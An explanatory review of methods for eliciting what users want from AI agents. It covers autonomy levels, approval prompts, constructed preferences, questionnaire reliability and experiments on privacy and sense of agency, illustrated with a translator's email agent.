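# Eliciting user preferences for AI agent behaviour: autonomy, control and social conduct

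## What users may want from an agent, and what counts as a preference

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or running code, to reach a goal a user has set. People differ in how much they want an agent to do unasked, when they want it to consult them, and how they want it to behave towards them and others. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, such as a questionnaire, a choice between described options, an interview, a trial with a working agent, a study of usage records or a statistical estimate from past behaviour. Developers need such procedures because someone has to choose every agent's defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them.

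The running example is a freelance translator who gives an agent access to her email and calendar. The agent can read incoming email, draft replies and move meetings, and it could send replies without asking her. On Monday a client emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday, and her calendar shows that Friday morning is free.

### Five things to have views on

The translator may care how much of the work the agent does. The agent could flag the client's email, draft a reply for the translator to send, or send the reply itself and change the calendar.

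She may also care about initiative, meaning who starts an action or a conversation. An agent could draft the same reply when she asks for it or as soon as the email arrives, and she could welcome one and find the other intrusive. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, cites earlier research suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves, and may resist when the system starts it.

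Final authority is a separate matter. The translator might let the agent do everything except the last step and keep that step for herself. One respondent to a survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) wanted a scheduling agent to find and coordinate times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". An agent's request for the user's permission before an action is called an approval prompt. Many agents also offer auto-approve, a setting that lets them act without these prompts.

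A veto is only one form of control, which covers all the user's means of directing, approving, stopping or undoing what an agent does. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that a user who keeps the final choice over whether to use AI-written text does not thereby control the action it leads to. If the approval prompt offers only "send" and "discard", the translator can block a clumsy reply but not repair it. More controls are not always better, though. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes five categories of control but also warns of choice fatigue, with web cookie banners as the precedent. The translator may also have a preference about how often the agent interrupts her.

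Users may also have preferences about an agent's social behaviour, including how warm its tone is, whether it tells a client that software wrote the message, and whether it objects when the user gives it a bad instruction. Some users want an agent that objects. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a paper on AI companions that can act on their own, one woman said her companion had complained that her standing instructions were too controlling. She deleted a large part of them. She also kept the right to step in when its tool use or memory updates went wrong, so the same person can want both an opinionated agent and control over it.

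Wheeler and colleagues make similar distinctions based on their data. They distinguish execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how far the human stays involved), leadership (how much the AI directs the activity) and authority (whether consequential actions remain subject to human approval or override), and conclude that these "need not move together". Their evidence for this is uneven, because respondents rated the amount of automation, collaboration and leadership they wanted on separate scales, whereas authority emerged from their written comments. Still, many of those comments asked for the AI to do a lot of the work and a human to make the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale running from "human does it" to "AI does it".

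### Roles for the user

Designers still need to summarise an agent's overall behaviour, and they usually do so with a scale of autonomy levels, ranked by how much the agent does without the user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user, and names each of its five levels after the role that remains for the user. Here are the roles, with the client's email as the test case.

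| Level and role | What happens to the client's email | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The translator reads it, decides to move the meeting and asks the agent for a draft. The agent may offer one unprompted but sends nothing until she approves. | She runs the whole workflow. |
| 2. Collaborator | She and the agent divide the inbox. It takes the scheduling, she keeps anything about fees, and each reports progress to the other. | She edits the agent's plan and drafts directly, and can take over its work at any moment. |
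| 3. Consultant | The agent plans the week's replies and asks what she prefers, for instance whether to keep Fridays free for deadlines. | She comments, requests changes and can pause the agent. She may be unable to take over or to edit the drafts herself. |
| 4. Approver | The agent picks Friday at ten, writes the reply and asks for a yes or a no, provided that she has put sending on the list of actions that need approval. | She draws up that list beforehand, supplies missing passwords, and approves or refuses. |
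| 5. Observer | The agent sends the reply and moves the meeting. If the new slot falls through, it finds another. | She reads a log, and can shut the agent off entirely. |

The consultant and approver roles are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions in both. A level 3 agent (consultant) asks open questions about what the user wants, while a level 4 agent (approver) asks the user to confirm a choice it has already made. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that a disengaged user may approve things without looking.

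"It sends replies without asking" describes both level 4 and level 5 in the table. A level 4 agent does so whenever the user has left sending off her list, and a level 5 agent always does so. The two levels differ in how much control she has, because at level 5 she can only switch the agent off. Suppose the translator wants the agent to answer all routine mail unasked but also wants to be able to jump in and rewrite a reply. This ordinary wish combines the amount of work from the bottom of the table with the means of intervention from level 2. The levels work well as a vocabulary for products, but as answer options in a questionnaire they would force people to settle several preferences with a single choice.

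Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's ability does not determine its autonomy. A highly capable agent can be told to consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. The level of autonomy is a design decision, so designers can base it on what users want. Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits this argument imperfectly. In what they call an assisted evaluation, testers run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then add help in stages until it passes a threshold. They assign the level from the help it needed, and an agent that passes alone counts as level 5. This measures how much involvement the agent requires, but the translator may want more or less than that.

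The role labels are also ambiguous, so two people who both say they would like "the consultant arrangement" could be asking for nearly opposite things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these user roles with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. On that scale, an AI consultant takes a substantive role only when a human calls on it, whereas the agent leads when the user is the consultant.

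Scales of this sort are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to grade risk, begins its history of these scales with the ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then divided a system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and argued that the right level depends on the function, so one system may have four different levels at once.

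For the translator, that could mean full automation for fetching and sorting mail, a lot for summarising long threads, less for deciding what to answer, and none for sending mail.

### Whole person, task or single action

A preference can be a general trait of a person ("I like to be asked"), or it can apply only to a particular task, kind of action or single action. Surveys find that people's wishes vary from task to task; *Assistant or Actor?* gives the example of a user who would delegate calendar scheduling but not sending email. One participant in *A Life of Its Own* expected her agent to discuss any change to its code or capabilities with her beforehand, but was content to review its routine activity afterwards. Another said she rarely interfered, but she had a forum post deleted and revised when her agent mentioned her occupation in it.

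Her case illustrates a problem with writing down a user's settings in advance. "Rarely interferes" is probably a fair description of her, but it would not have predicted the one intervention she cared about.

### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

The word "preference" has three meanings in this field. A stated preference is what a person says she wants in answers, ratings or written instructions, as when the translator types "always check with me before writing to a client" into the agent's settings. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. If she approves two hundred drafts in a row without changing a word and then turns on auto-approve, an observer would naturally infer that she does not want the agent to check with her. A reflective preference is what she endorses after experience and consideration, for example after she has used the agent for three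 months, dealt with one embarrassing message to a client, and thought about what the time saved was worth.

None of the three fully shows what a user wants, and they can conflict. Statements take little effort to make and may rest on a poor idea of what the agent does. Choices involve giving something up, but they need interpreting. Two hundred approvals in a row could mean that the drafts were good, that she had stopped reading them, or that the approve button was the quickest way to clear the screen.

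Reflective preference is in principle the most attractive standard of the three, but nobody can observe it directly. A researcher who wants to know what the translator endorses on reflection still has to ask her or watch her. In practice, the term therefore describes the conditions behind an answer or a choice: whether she has used the agent, knows what it did and has had time to think. Experience can also weaken an objection without resolving it. After three months she may accept unsupervised replies because they proved harmless, or because she has got used to them.

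### Preferences that people make up as they answer

All of this assumes that the translator already has a preference to find. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering the question. He opens with a joke that Tversky and Thaler had used about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The evidence on preferences fits the third umpire's view.

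The central evidence is the preference reversal. Standard theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, the principle that someone's ranking of two options should not depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When asked to choose, people split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

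The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals with experiments designed to rule out thirteen possible explanations, using special incentives and putting economists in charge, but the reversals still occurred. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced only 10% of the reversal patterns to circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and the other 90% to the change of method between choosing and pricing. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the sums of money when they price a bet and give more weight to the odds when they choose between bets. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the experimenters replaced the money prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

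A related result is closer to the questions people are asked about agents. When asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his co-workers call this the prominence effect, in which the attribute that people consider most important counts for more when they choose than when they balance one quantity against another.

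Before the translator has used an agent, she has no stored answer to "should it send replies without asking?" and will assemble one from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic claims this only for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and letting software write to her clients is at least unfamiliar. If a survey has her choose between an agent that always asks and one that never does, the risk of a disastrous message will probably dominate her answer. If it instead asks how many minutes saved per day would make up for one misjudged reply a month, she may be far more permissive. This is a prediction by analogy, since Slovic's evidence comes from gambles, public programmes and consumer goods, but it would be surprising if software were different.

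Her answer can still be useful. Slovic quotes a proposal that researchers should work as architects who help people build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists who dig up a finished one. For agents, that would mean showing her what the agent does and what can go wrong before asking what she prefers. She may also have relevant experience to draw on, such as years of working with a human assistant. Preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An email agent provides plenty of repetition but patchier feedback, because a client who takes offence at a curt reply may never mention it. People's views on everyday actions therefore probably settle well before their views on rare and serious ones.

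### Reliability and validity

Any method of elicitation can be judged by its reliability and validity. A method is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what the researcher intends. A researcher can check reliability by asking the translator the same question again two weeks later. Validity is harder to check because the researcher needs some independent idea of what the right answer would look like.

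A measure can be reliable without being valid. The translator might rate her desired automation at four out of five every time she is asked, meaning that she wants the agent to draft replies, while the researcher takes her rating as permission for the agent to send them. Wheeler and colleagues criticize their own field for this problem, arguing that a single measure of how much of a task people want the AI to do is too coarse to capture what they want. The same problem occurs when a developer uses an answer about agents in general to set the default for one particular action.

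Constructed preferences complicate both tests. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers stuck to their reversed pattern even though it let the experimenters keep taking money from them, so choosing and pricing can each give a stable answer and still contradict one another. Repeating either method alone would not have revealed the contradiction. Unstable answers are also hard to interpret. If the translator wants approval prompts in March but not in June, the question may have been poor, or she may have learned something about the agent since March. A researcher can tell which only by knowing what happened to her between the two answers.

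## Questionnaires and rating scales

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to find out what many people want from an agent. Everyone answers the same questions, so researchers can compare people and tasks, and check reliability by asking again later. The answers are stated preferences, though, usually about agents the respondents have never used.

### How researchers word the questions

The most direct method is to have people pick a level on a scale of autonomy. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* for 14 car functions, including sending a text message, adjusting the seat and overtaking the vehicle ahead. At their level 0, the driver performs the task without help. At level 1 the system suggests options, at level 2 it acts once the driver approves, at level 3 it acts unless the driver vetoes, and at level 4 it simply acts. For the translator, level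 3 could mean that a finished reply appears on her screen and is sent after a minute unless she stops it. The 126 respondents, most of whom lived in Germany, answered for every function in one online survey of about 40 minutes. They could tick several levels for a function, but in 89% of cases ticked only one.

Other researchers ask how much of a task people would hand over. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers rated only tasks from their own occupation that they had done before. The question began "If an AI system can do this task for you completely" and continued "how much do you want it to do it for you?", with five answers from "not at all" to "entirely".

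Wheeler and colleagues asked almost the same question about everyday life, with answers ranging from "none" to "the entire amount". Their 289 respondents were US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine domains such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and showed each person one randomly chosen scenario per domain. This produced 2,601 answers, an average of fewer than 60 per scenario.

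Researchers can also present a statement and ask how far people agree with it, usually on a five-point or seven-point scale. Zepf's respondents rated each car function this way on twelve characteristics, such as whether carrying it out could create a safety risk or embarrass them. Researchers can add up the ratings of several statements to measure one general trait. The best-known example for control is the Desirability of Control Scale, which the psychologists Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published in 1979. Its items include "I enjoy making my own decisions". Scales for an agent's social conduct, covered in a later section, work the same way.

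The car scale avoids one ambiguity of the share-of-work question, where "a lot" could cover both drafting and sending. If the translator wants the agent to write every reply but send none, she would choose level 2. That answer settles whether the agent needs her approval, but not whether it should start drafting on its own or wait until she asks.

### How much people say they would hand over

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 69% of answers fell between "none" (16%) and "the entire amount" (15%). On a scale from 0 to 4, travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). Communication, the translator's domain, also had the most requests for complete automation, at 25% of answers.

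The drivers were more cautious. Most functions averaged between level 1 and level 2, and drivers most often chose levels 0 (no help) and 2 (act after approval). Zepf and colleagues report averages of 2.77 for providing a weather update, 1.48 for overtaking, 1.15 for sending a text message and 0.53 for starting a film. These averages are useful for comparing functions but hard to use as settings. Some drivers wanted no help with overtaking and others were happy for the car to do it without asking, so the average of 1.48 does not mean that drivers want something halfway between suggestions and approval prompts.

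Workers gave 46.1% of tasks a "positive" rating for automation, which Shao and colleagues define as an average above 3 on the five-point scale. But point 3 is labelled "moderately", so a task averaging 2.9 counts as not positive even though its workers want the AI to do a moderate amount of it. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. Because so many tasks are close to the cut-off, moving it could change the 46.1% figure substantially. Workers also could not express active opposition, since the lowest answer was "not at all".

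Questions asked just before a rating may also affect it. Shao and colleagues first asked workers how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They included these questions to encourage considered answers. Workers did want less automation for tasks they enjoyed or associated with job loss (correlations of −0.28 and −0.22). But if people construct preferences as they answer, the questions also influence the preferences they report. The study had no comparison group that rated the tasks without these questions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

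### The assumption that the AI can do the job

Both versions of the share-of-work question assume that the AI can do the whole task. This helps the survey stay relevant as AI systems change, because the answers depend less on the faults of current products. However, the answers apply to a hypothetical agent. If the translator says she would hand over "the entire amount" of her email to an agent that could handle it completely, a developer cannot conclude that she wants today's agent to send her mail.

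Respondents also probably do not accept the assumption that the agent can do the task completely. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an AI agent to complete each task, and this was the strongest predictor of desired automation that they measured. Each extra point of trust on the five-point scale was associated with 0.47 extra points of desired automation, after adjusting for the domain, the respondent's background and the other answers about the task. The figure was 0.20 for desired AI leadership, 0.07 for expected savings and −0.08 for worry that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made practically no difference. If respondents had been picturing a fully capable agent, their trust in its ability should have mattered less. Many were probably thinking of the AI they already knew.

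The result does not show that raising trust would make people want more automation. People answered both questions in one sitting about the same hypothetical agent, and "how much would you want it to do?" is similar to "how much do you trust it to do this?" The automation question also always came well before the trust question, so someone who had already asked for a lot of automation may have felt some pressure to report a matching level of trust.

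### Doing the work and staying involved

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, wanting more automation did not generally go with wanting less collaboration. Learning had the third-highest average rating for desired automation and was also among the domains rated highest for collaboration. In an analysis that adjusted for trust, leadership and the other variables, a one-point difference in collaboration went with a difference of 0.01 points in automation (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.05). Collaboration ratings therefore added almost nothing to a prediction of how much automation someone wanted.

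However, the wording of the collaboration question weakens the conclusion about what people want. The survey asked "how much collaboration between you and the AI would be needed for successful completion?", which calls for a judgement about the task. The translator could reply that answering a client needs little collaboration, and still want to read every reply because she likes to know what goes out under her name. The survey shows that people give separate answers about automation and collaboration, but it is less direct evidence that they have separate desires.

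The same difficulty affects a prominent finding about workers. Shao and colleagues introduced a Human Agency Scale with five levels, from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations studied. The researchers call this the level workers desire, but the question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". The description of H3 also includes the phrase "outperforming either alone", which makes it attractive to anyone who wants the work done well.

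Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks, to compare workers' wishes with what is technically feasible. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, and the same level for 26.9%. The researchers think this could cause friction, since workers may want to stay involved where the technology does not require it. They may be right, but both groups judged what a task needs, so the gap could equally come from a disagreement about how good the agents are. Workers knew more about the tasks than the experts did, but less about the agents. Asking people how much involvement they would want even if the agent did not need them would separate the two explanations.

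### Asking for a price

Prices are less vague than labels such as "a lot", since ten dollars is the same amount for everyone, but a single extreme answer can distort the average. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to type in what they would pay for an automated version of each task. For a one-time service, the median was $10 and 29% of the answers were zero. One in twenty answers was $200 or more, and the highest was $200,000. That one answer adds about $82 to the average of the 2,429 usable answers, so the median is a much safer measure of how the public values agents. Monthly prices had a median of $5 and a maximum of $5,000.

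The extreme answers may be jokes or mistakes, but even the plausible ones are hard to interpret because respondents had no product in front of them, no usual price for comparison and no obligation to pay. The incentive-compatible methods in the next section, by contrast, make an honest price the respondent's best answer. The prices also ranked the domains differently from the automation ratings. Travel had the highest rating for desired automation but a median price of only $5, while workplace tasks had the highest median price ($15) and a below-average automation rating. People may want an agent to take over a chore completely and still consider the chore worth very little. Desired automation predicted whether respondents would pay anything, but not how much those willing to pay would offer.

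### What one slider per user could capture

Many products could reduce all these questions to a single setting, such as a slider from "always ask me" to "work independently". A slider works well if people differ mainly in how much autonomy they want to give in general. The car survey data can be used to test whether this is so, because every respondent rated every function.

Zepf and colleagues attribute 20% of the variance (a measure of how much answers differ) in drivers' preferred levels of autonomy to differences between functions. For example, drivers in general want more autonomy for weather updates than for starting a film. Another 20% comes from differences between drivers, some of whom generally choose higher levels than others. The remaining 60% combines drivers' individual views of particular functions with noise.

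The average over all 14 functions is about 1.6, and text messages average about 0.4 lower. For example, a driver whose answers run 0.5 higher than other people's would have an expected text-message level of 1.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.7, which is close to "act after I approve". If she chooses level 0 because a voice assistant once sent a message to the wrong person, the gap of 1.7 levels counts towards the 60%.

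A slider can capture only the general difference between people, so even a perfectly adjusted one would leave 80% of the variance unexplained. If the designer also gave each function its own sensible default, 60% would remain. Because variance is based on squared errors, the typical error would still be 77% (the square root of 0.6) of the error from giving every driver the same level for every function. Similarly, moving the translator's slider towards independence might correctly let the agent sort mail and propose meeting times, but it would also let the agent send replies to clients.

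These percentages come from 126 drivers and 14 quite varied functions. Differences between functions would account for a smaller share if the functions were very similar, and the split may be different for an email agent. Still, the result is some evidence against using a single slider.

The survey cannot show how well the obvious alternative, a separate setting for each function, would work. Each person rated each function's autonomy only once, so researchers cannot tell a lasting preference from a hasty or chance answer. If the driver above chooses level 0 for text messages, she may have a firm objection, or she may have clicked in a hurry. She may also have pictured a message to her boss when she would normally think of her husband, since the survey gave no scenarios and people had to imagine their own.

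Only repeated measurement can separate stable preferences from noise. Researchers could ask the same drivers the same questions a few weeks later and again subtract the averages for the person and the function. If the driver is again far below her expected level for text messages, that is evidence of a real preference. The correlation between all drivers' remaining gaps in the two surveys estimates how much of the 60% is stable. With a correlation of 0.75, about 45 percentage points would reflect stable preferences and 15 would be noise, which would clearly justify separate settings. With a correlation of 0.1, only 6 points would be stable, and a developer who stored each answer as a setting would mostly be storing noise. The interval between surveys needs some thought, because drivers who remember their answers would look too consistent, while a real change of mind would look like noise.

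### Predicting people and ranking functions

Zepf and colleagues hoped to infer how much autonomy people want a function to have from its characteristics. On average, respondents chose lower levels of autonomy for functions thought to carry a safety, social or privacy risk, and higher levels for functions that could increase safety. The researchers trained several statistical models to predict which levels a respondent had ticked from that respondent's ratings of the twelve characteristics.

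The models predicted people's choices poorly. The researchers scored them with the F1 measure, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of people's actual choices that it predicts. The best model scored 42%, compared with 37% for a rule that always predicts all five levels. A model given only the function's name, and no one's ratings of it, did about as well as the best model, at 43%. When the researchers withheld each function in turn and predicted it from the other 13, the scores fell to between 39% and 40%.

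The models did considerably better on whole functions. For the withheld functions, the correlation between predicted and actual averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 across models, where 1 would mean exactly the right order. The models predicted the order more accurately than the levels. One model placed every function between 1.42 and 2.03, while the actual averages ran from 0.51 to 2.81. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 14 functions.

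The ratings can rank functions fairly well even if they predict individual preferences poorly, because averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals. When 126 people rate automatic texting, one driver's aversion and another's enthusiasm largely offset each other. A car designer could reasonably use the ratings to guess that drivers will want less autonomy for a new function with social risks than for one without, but could learn little from them about what the next customer wants.

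This cancelling out requires many respondents, and the worker survey had few for each task. Shao and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of the variance in desired automation lay between tasks, after adjusting for worker characteristics such as age, education and attitudes to AI. They collected 7,016 ratings, which is at most about eight per task on average. The random error in a task's average therefore has more than twice the variance of the real differences between tasks. This makes the top of their ranking somewhat suspect, including the 5.00 that tax preparers gave to scheduling client appointments, as well as the low score of 1.50 that ticket agents gave to tracing lost baggage. The findings for all 844 tasks taken together are more reliable.

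Shao and colleagues responded to the low figure by analysing 238 "high-signal" tasks, where the share of variance between tasks rose to about 40%. But they had selected those tasks because workers agreed about them and their averages were far from the overall mean. Selecting tasks this way raises the share almost automatically, so the result offers little reassurance about the other 606 tasks.

### General traits

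A developer could measure how much a person likes to be in control, without asking about agents, and set the agent accordingly. The Desirability of Control Scale has 20 statements, each rated from 1 to 7 and then summed. Five statements are scored in reverse, according to the instructions in Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo's *The Desirability of Control Scale DC* (2024). One of these is "Others usually know what is best for me", where agreement suggests a low desire for control. Reversed items also reduce the distortion from respondents who agree with everything. Scores correlated at only 0.11 with a questionnaire measuring the wish to make a good impression, so high scores do not simply reflect that wish.

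There is some evidence that the scale measures desire for control and that other people can notice this trait. In *The Desirability of Control Scale* (McCutcheon, 2000), graduate students recruited 94 people in the Orlando area and privately named those they thought had a particularly high or low desire for control. The 30 people named as high scored 109.5 on average, and the 15 named as low scored 90.5.

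A general desire for control is a limited guide to the settings someone wants for an agent, because wishes about agents are often specific. If the variance splits as it did in the car survey, even a perfect measure of a person's general attitude would correlate at only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with their answer about a single function. The Desirability of Control Scale would do worse, because it measures the desire to run one's own life rather than to supervise software. The translator may have become a freelancer because she hates taking orders, and may still be delighted to have an agent deal with her calendar. Zepf and colleagues collected short measures of personality and of people's readiness to trust automation, but left the relationship with preferred autonomy to future research.

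### Cronbach's alpha and what it leaves out

Researchers who add several items, such as statements rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), into one score usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items are related. An alpha near 1 means that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others.

| Person | "Ask me before contacting anyone" | "I want to approve messages in my name" | "I would rather confirm than undo" | Total |
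|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Chloe | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The variances of the three items are 2.5, 2 and 1, which add up to 5.5. The variance of the totals is 14.5. It is much larger because the items rise and fall together, so the differences between people accumulate. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be just 5.5. Alpha uses this comparison, with *k* standing for the number of items:

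α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here that is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 or 0.8 as respectable, so this short scale looks excellent.

Yet the score could be measuring something other than a wish for control. Ana may agree with all three statements because she thinks current agents are unreliable, and she might stop wanting approval prompts once she had a more reliable one. Agreeing with any of the statements also raises the score, so someone who tends to agree with statements in general would score high too. In both cases the answers would be consistent, but a developer would be wrong to treat them as lasting preferences about control.

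Alpha can also be high because questions repeat each other. Asking the same question three times in slightly different words would produce a high alpha but very little information. Wheeler and colleagues combined two privacy questions into one score, one about the sharing of personal data with third parties and the other about the AI inferring sensitive information. The answers had a correlation of 0.91, which gave an alpha of 0.954. That correlation is a good reason to combine the questions, but it also suggests that respondents barely distinguished between two risks that a privacy engineer would handle quite differently.

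A long scale can reach a respectable alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. McCutcheon found alphas of 0.78 and 0.76 for the Desirability of Control Scale in two samples, close to the original results from 1979. With 20 items, an alpha of 0.78 requires an average correlation of only about 0.15 between pairs of items, whereas a three-item scale would need about 0.54. The longer scale can therefore include items that contribute nothing. In the first sample, a statement about avoiding situations on the road where another driver's mistake could cause an injury had a correlation of −0.04 with the rest of the scale. Careful driving has little to do with wanting to be in charge, but including the item barely lowered the overall alpha.

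Testing a questionnaire's validity requires comparing its scores with evidence from outside it. In the second sample, McCutcheon asked recruiters to name the people most and least likely to seek leadership in a group. The two groups' average scores were 104.3 and 98.7, a difference in the expected direction but too small to be statistically significant with 45 people. The scale may be at fault, or the sample may have been too small, but McCutcheon leans towards the explanation that a desire to control one's own life may not include a desire to lead others. For an agent, the equivalent check would be whether people who score high on a control scale keep their approval prompts switched on.

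## Scenario experiments, trade-off choices and prices

Wheeler and colleagues found that people who trust an agent more also want it to do more, but their questionnaire could not show whether trust was the cause. A vignette experiment can answer that kind of question. Respondents judge a short description of a situation, called a vignette, and researchers randomly vary its details from one respondent to the next.

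### What random variation adds

Suppose half the respondents read about an email agent that misjudges one reply in a thousand, and the other half about one that misjudges one in twenty. Everyone then says how much of their mail they would hand over to the agent. Because respondents were assigned to the versions at random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, caution, experience with AI and everything else that might affect the answers. If the first group would hand over clearly more, the difference in the described error rates is the reason.

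A plain survey offers no such protection. If users with approval prompts trust their agents less, the prompts may have made them suspicious, or suspicious people may have kept the prompts switched on. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age.

An experiment can vary several features at once. Combining the two error rates with two rules (the agent asks before sending, or it doesn't) gives four versions. Comparing responses to them also shows whether being asked matters more when the agent is unreliable. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction.

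Random assignment does not control what respondents infer from a description, though. Someone told that an agent sends mail without asking may assume that its makers have tested it thoroughly, and her answer then reflects that assumption as well as the missing prompt. Stating the error rate in every version reduces this problem. The experiment also measures only an average effect, so it can show that approval prompts reassure people in general even if some people find them maddening.

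### Approval prompts and private information

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also assigned the agent's features at random, but used a working agent instead of a written description. Each of their 450 US participants joined a text chat, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) wrote five messages on the participant's behalf, and software played the colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, participants had supplied real details about themselves, including three they would not want the others to know, such as a therapist's appointment or credit card debt.

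The experiment combined three levels of autonomy with three levels of personalisation and assigned 50 people to each of the nine combinations. One agent needed approval for every message. Another sent messages by itself but held back any that a second AI model flagged as sensitive, and asked the participant about those. A third sent everything while the participant watched. For personalisation, the agent had access to everything the participant had supplied, only the harmless details, or nothing. Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent again on seven-point scales.

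The published coefficients give these differences in privacy concern, compared with an agent that asks about every message:

| What the agent knew | Agent that asks only about flagged messages | Agent that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the secrets | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| Harmless details only | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| Nothing about the participant | +1.03 | +0.63 |

Among participants whose agent knew their secrets, selective asking lowered concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49. Their willingness to use the agent rose by 0.67, which was not statistically significant. The table shows reduced concern only for this group, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a general benefit of asking at the right moment. When the agent knew no secrets, people who approved every message were about a point less concerned than people whose agent asked selectively. This is probably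 because an agent with no secrets to leak had almost nothing to flag. The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, so this agent almost always sent messages without asking.

This changes how to read the paper's main claim that selective asking weakens the effect of personalisation. Giving the agent all of a participant's information rather than none raised concern by 2.07 points when participants approved every message, and by 0.24 when the agent asked selectively. More than half of that reduction (1.03 of 1.82 points) arises because people whose agent knew nothing about them were more concerned when it asked selectively, which designers would not count as a benefit.

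Participants whose agent knew their secrets also felt more in control when it asked selectively than when they approved everything, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them. This is more plausible for someone who handles eighty emails a day than for a participant who approved five messages. The researchers also conclude that the feeling of control explains the effects on concern and trust. Randomisation doesn't support this conclusion, because they randomly assigned autonomy levels but not feelings of control. A relaxed temperament, for example, might make people both feel more in control and worry less.

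The evidence that selective asking helps users catch leaks is weak. Every agent that knew the secrets revealed at least one. Of the 50 participants in each group, 34 noticed a leak with selective asking, 31 when they approved every message and 29 when they only watched. Chance could easily produce the three-person difference between the first two groups. Fewer people removed a secret with selective asking (28) than when they approved every message (30).

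The researchers also replaced 11 participants for whom the detector had missed leaks and caught none, so that everyone experienced the agent as intended. This makes selective asking look somewhat better than it would with an equally fallible detector in a real product. When they reran the analysis without anyone who had experienced a detector error, the drop in concern grew from 0.79 to 1.12. How much people like selective asking therefore depends on how well the agent chooses when to ask.

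### Who gives the instructions

Users may care who determines an agent's behaviour as well as how much it does alone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four versions of a household robot to 21 people recruited at an American university. For each version, participants answered six questions about their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their consequences. The scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are predictions from the researchers' statistical model.

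| Version of the robot | Sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations and then acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Autonomous action lowered the score by 0.87 points when the user had taught the robot. When a third party was involved, it made almost no difference whether the robot acted alone or the operator steered it. In that case, the model adds 1.25 points for participants who trusted the third party. If the same holds for email, the translator would feel more in charge of an agent that follows her own rules ("offer regular clients any free morning") than of one that follows its maker's, even if both send replies unasked.

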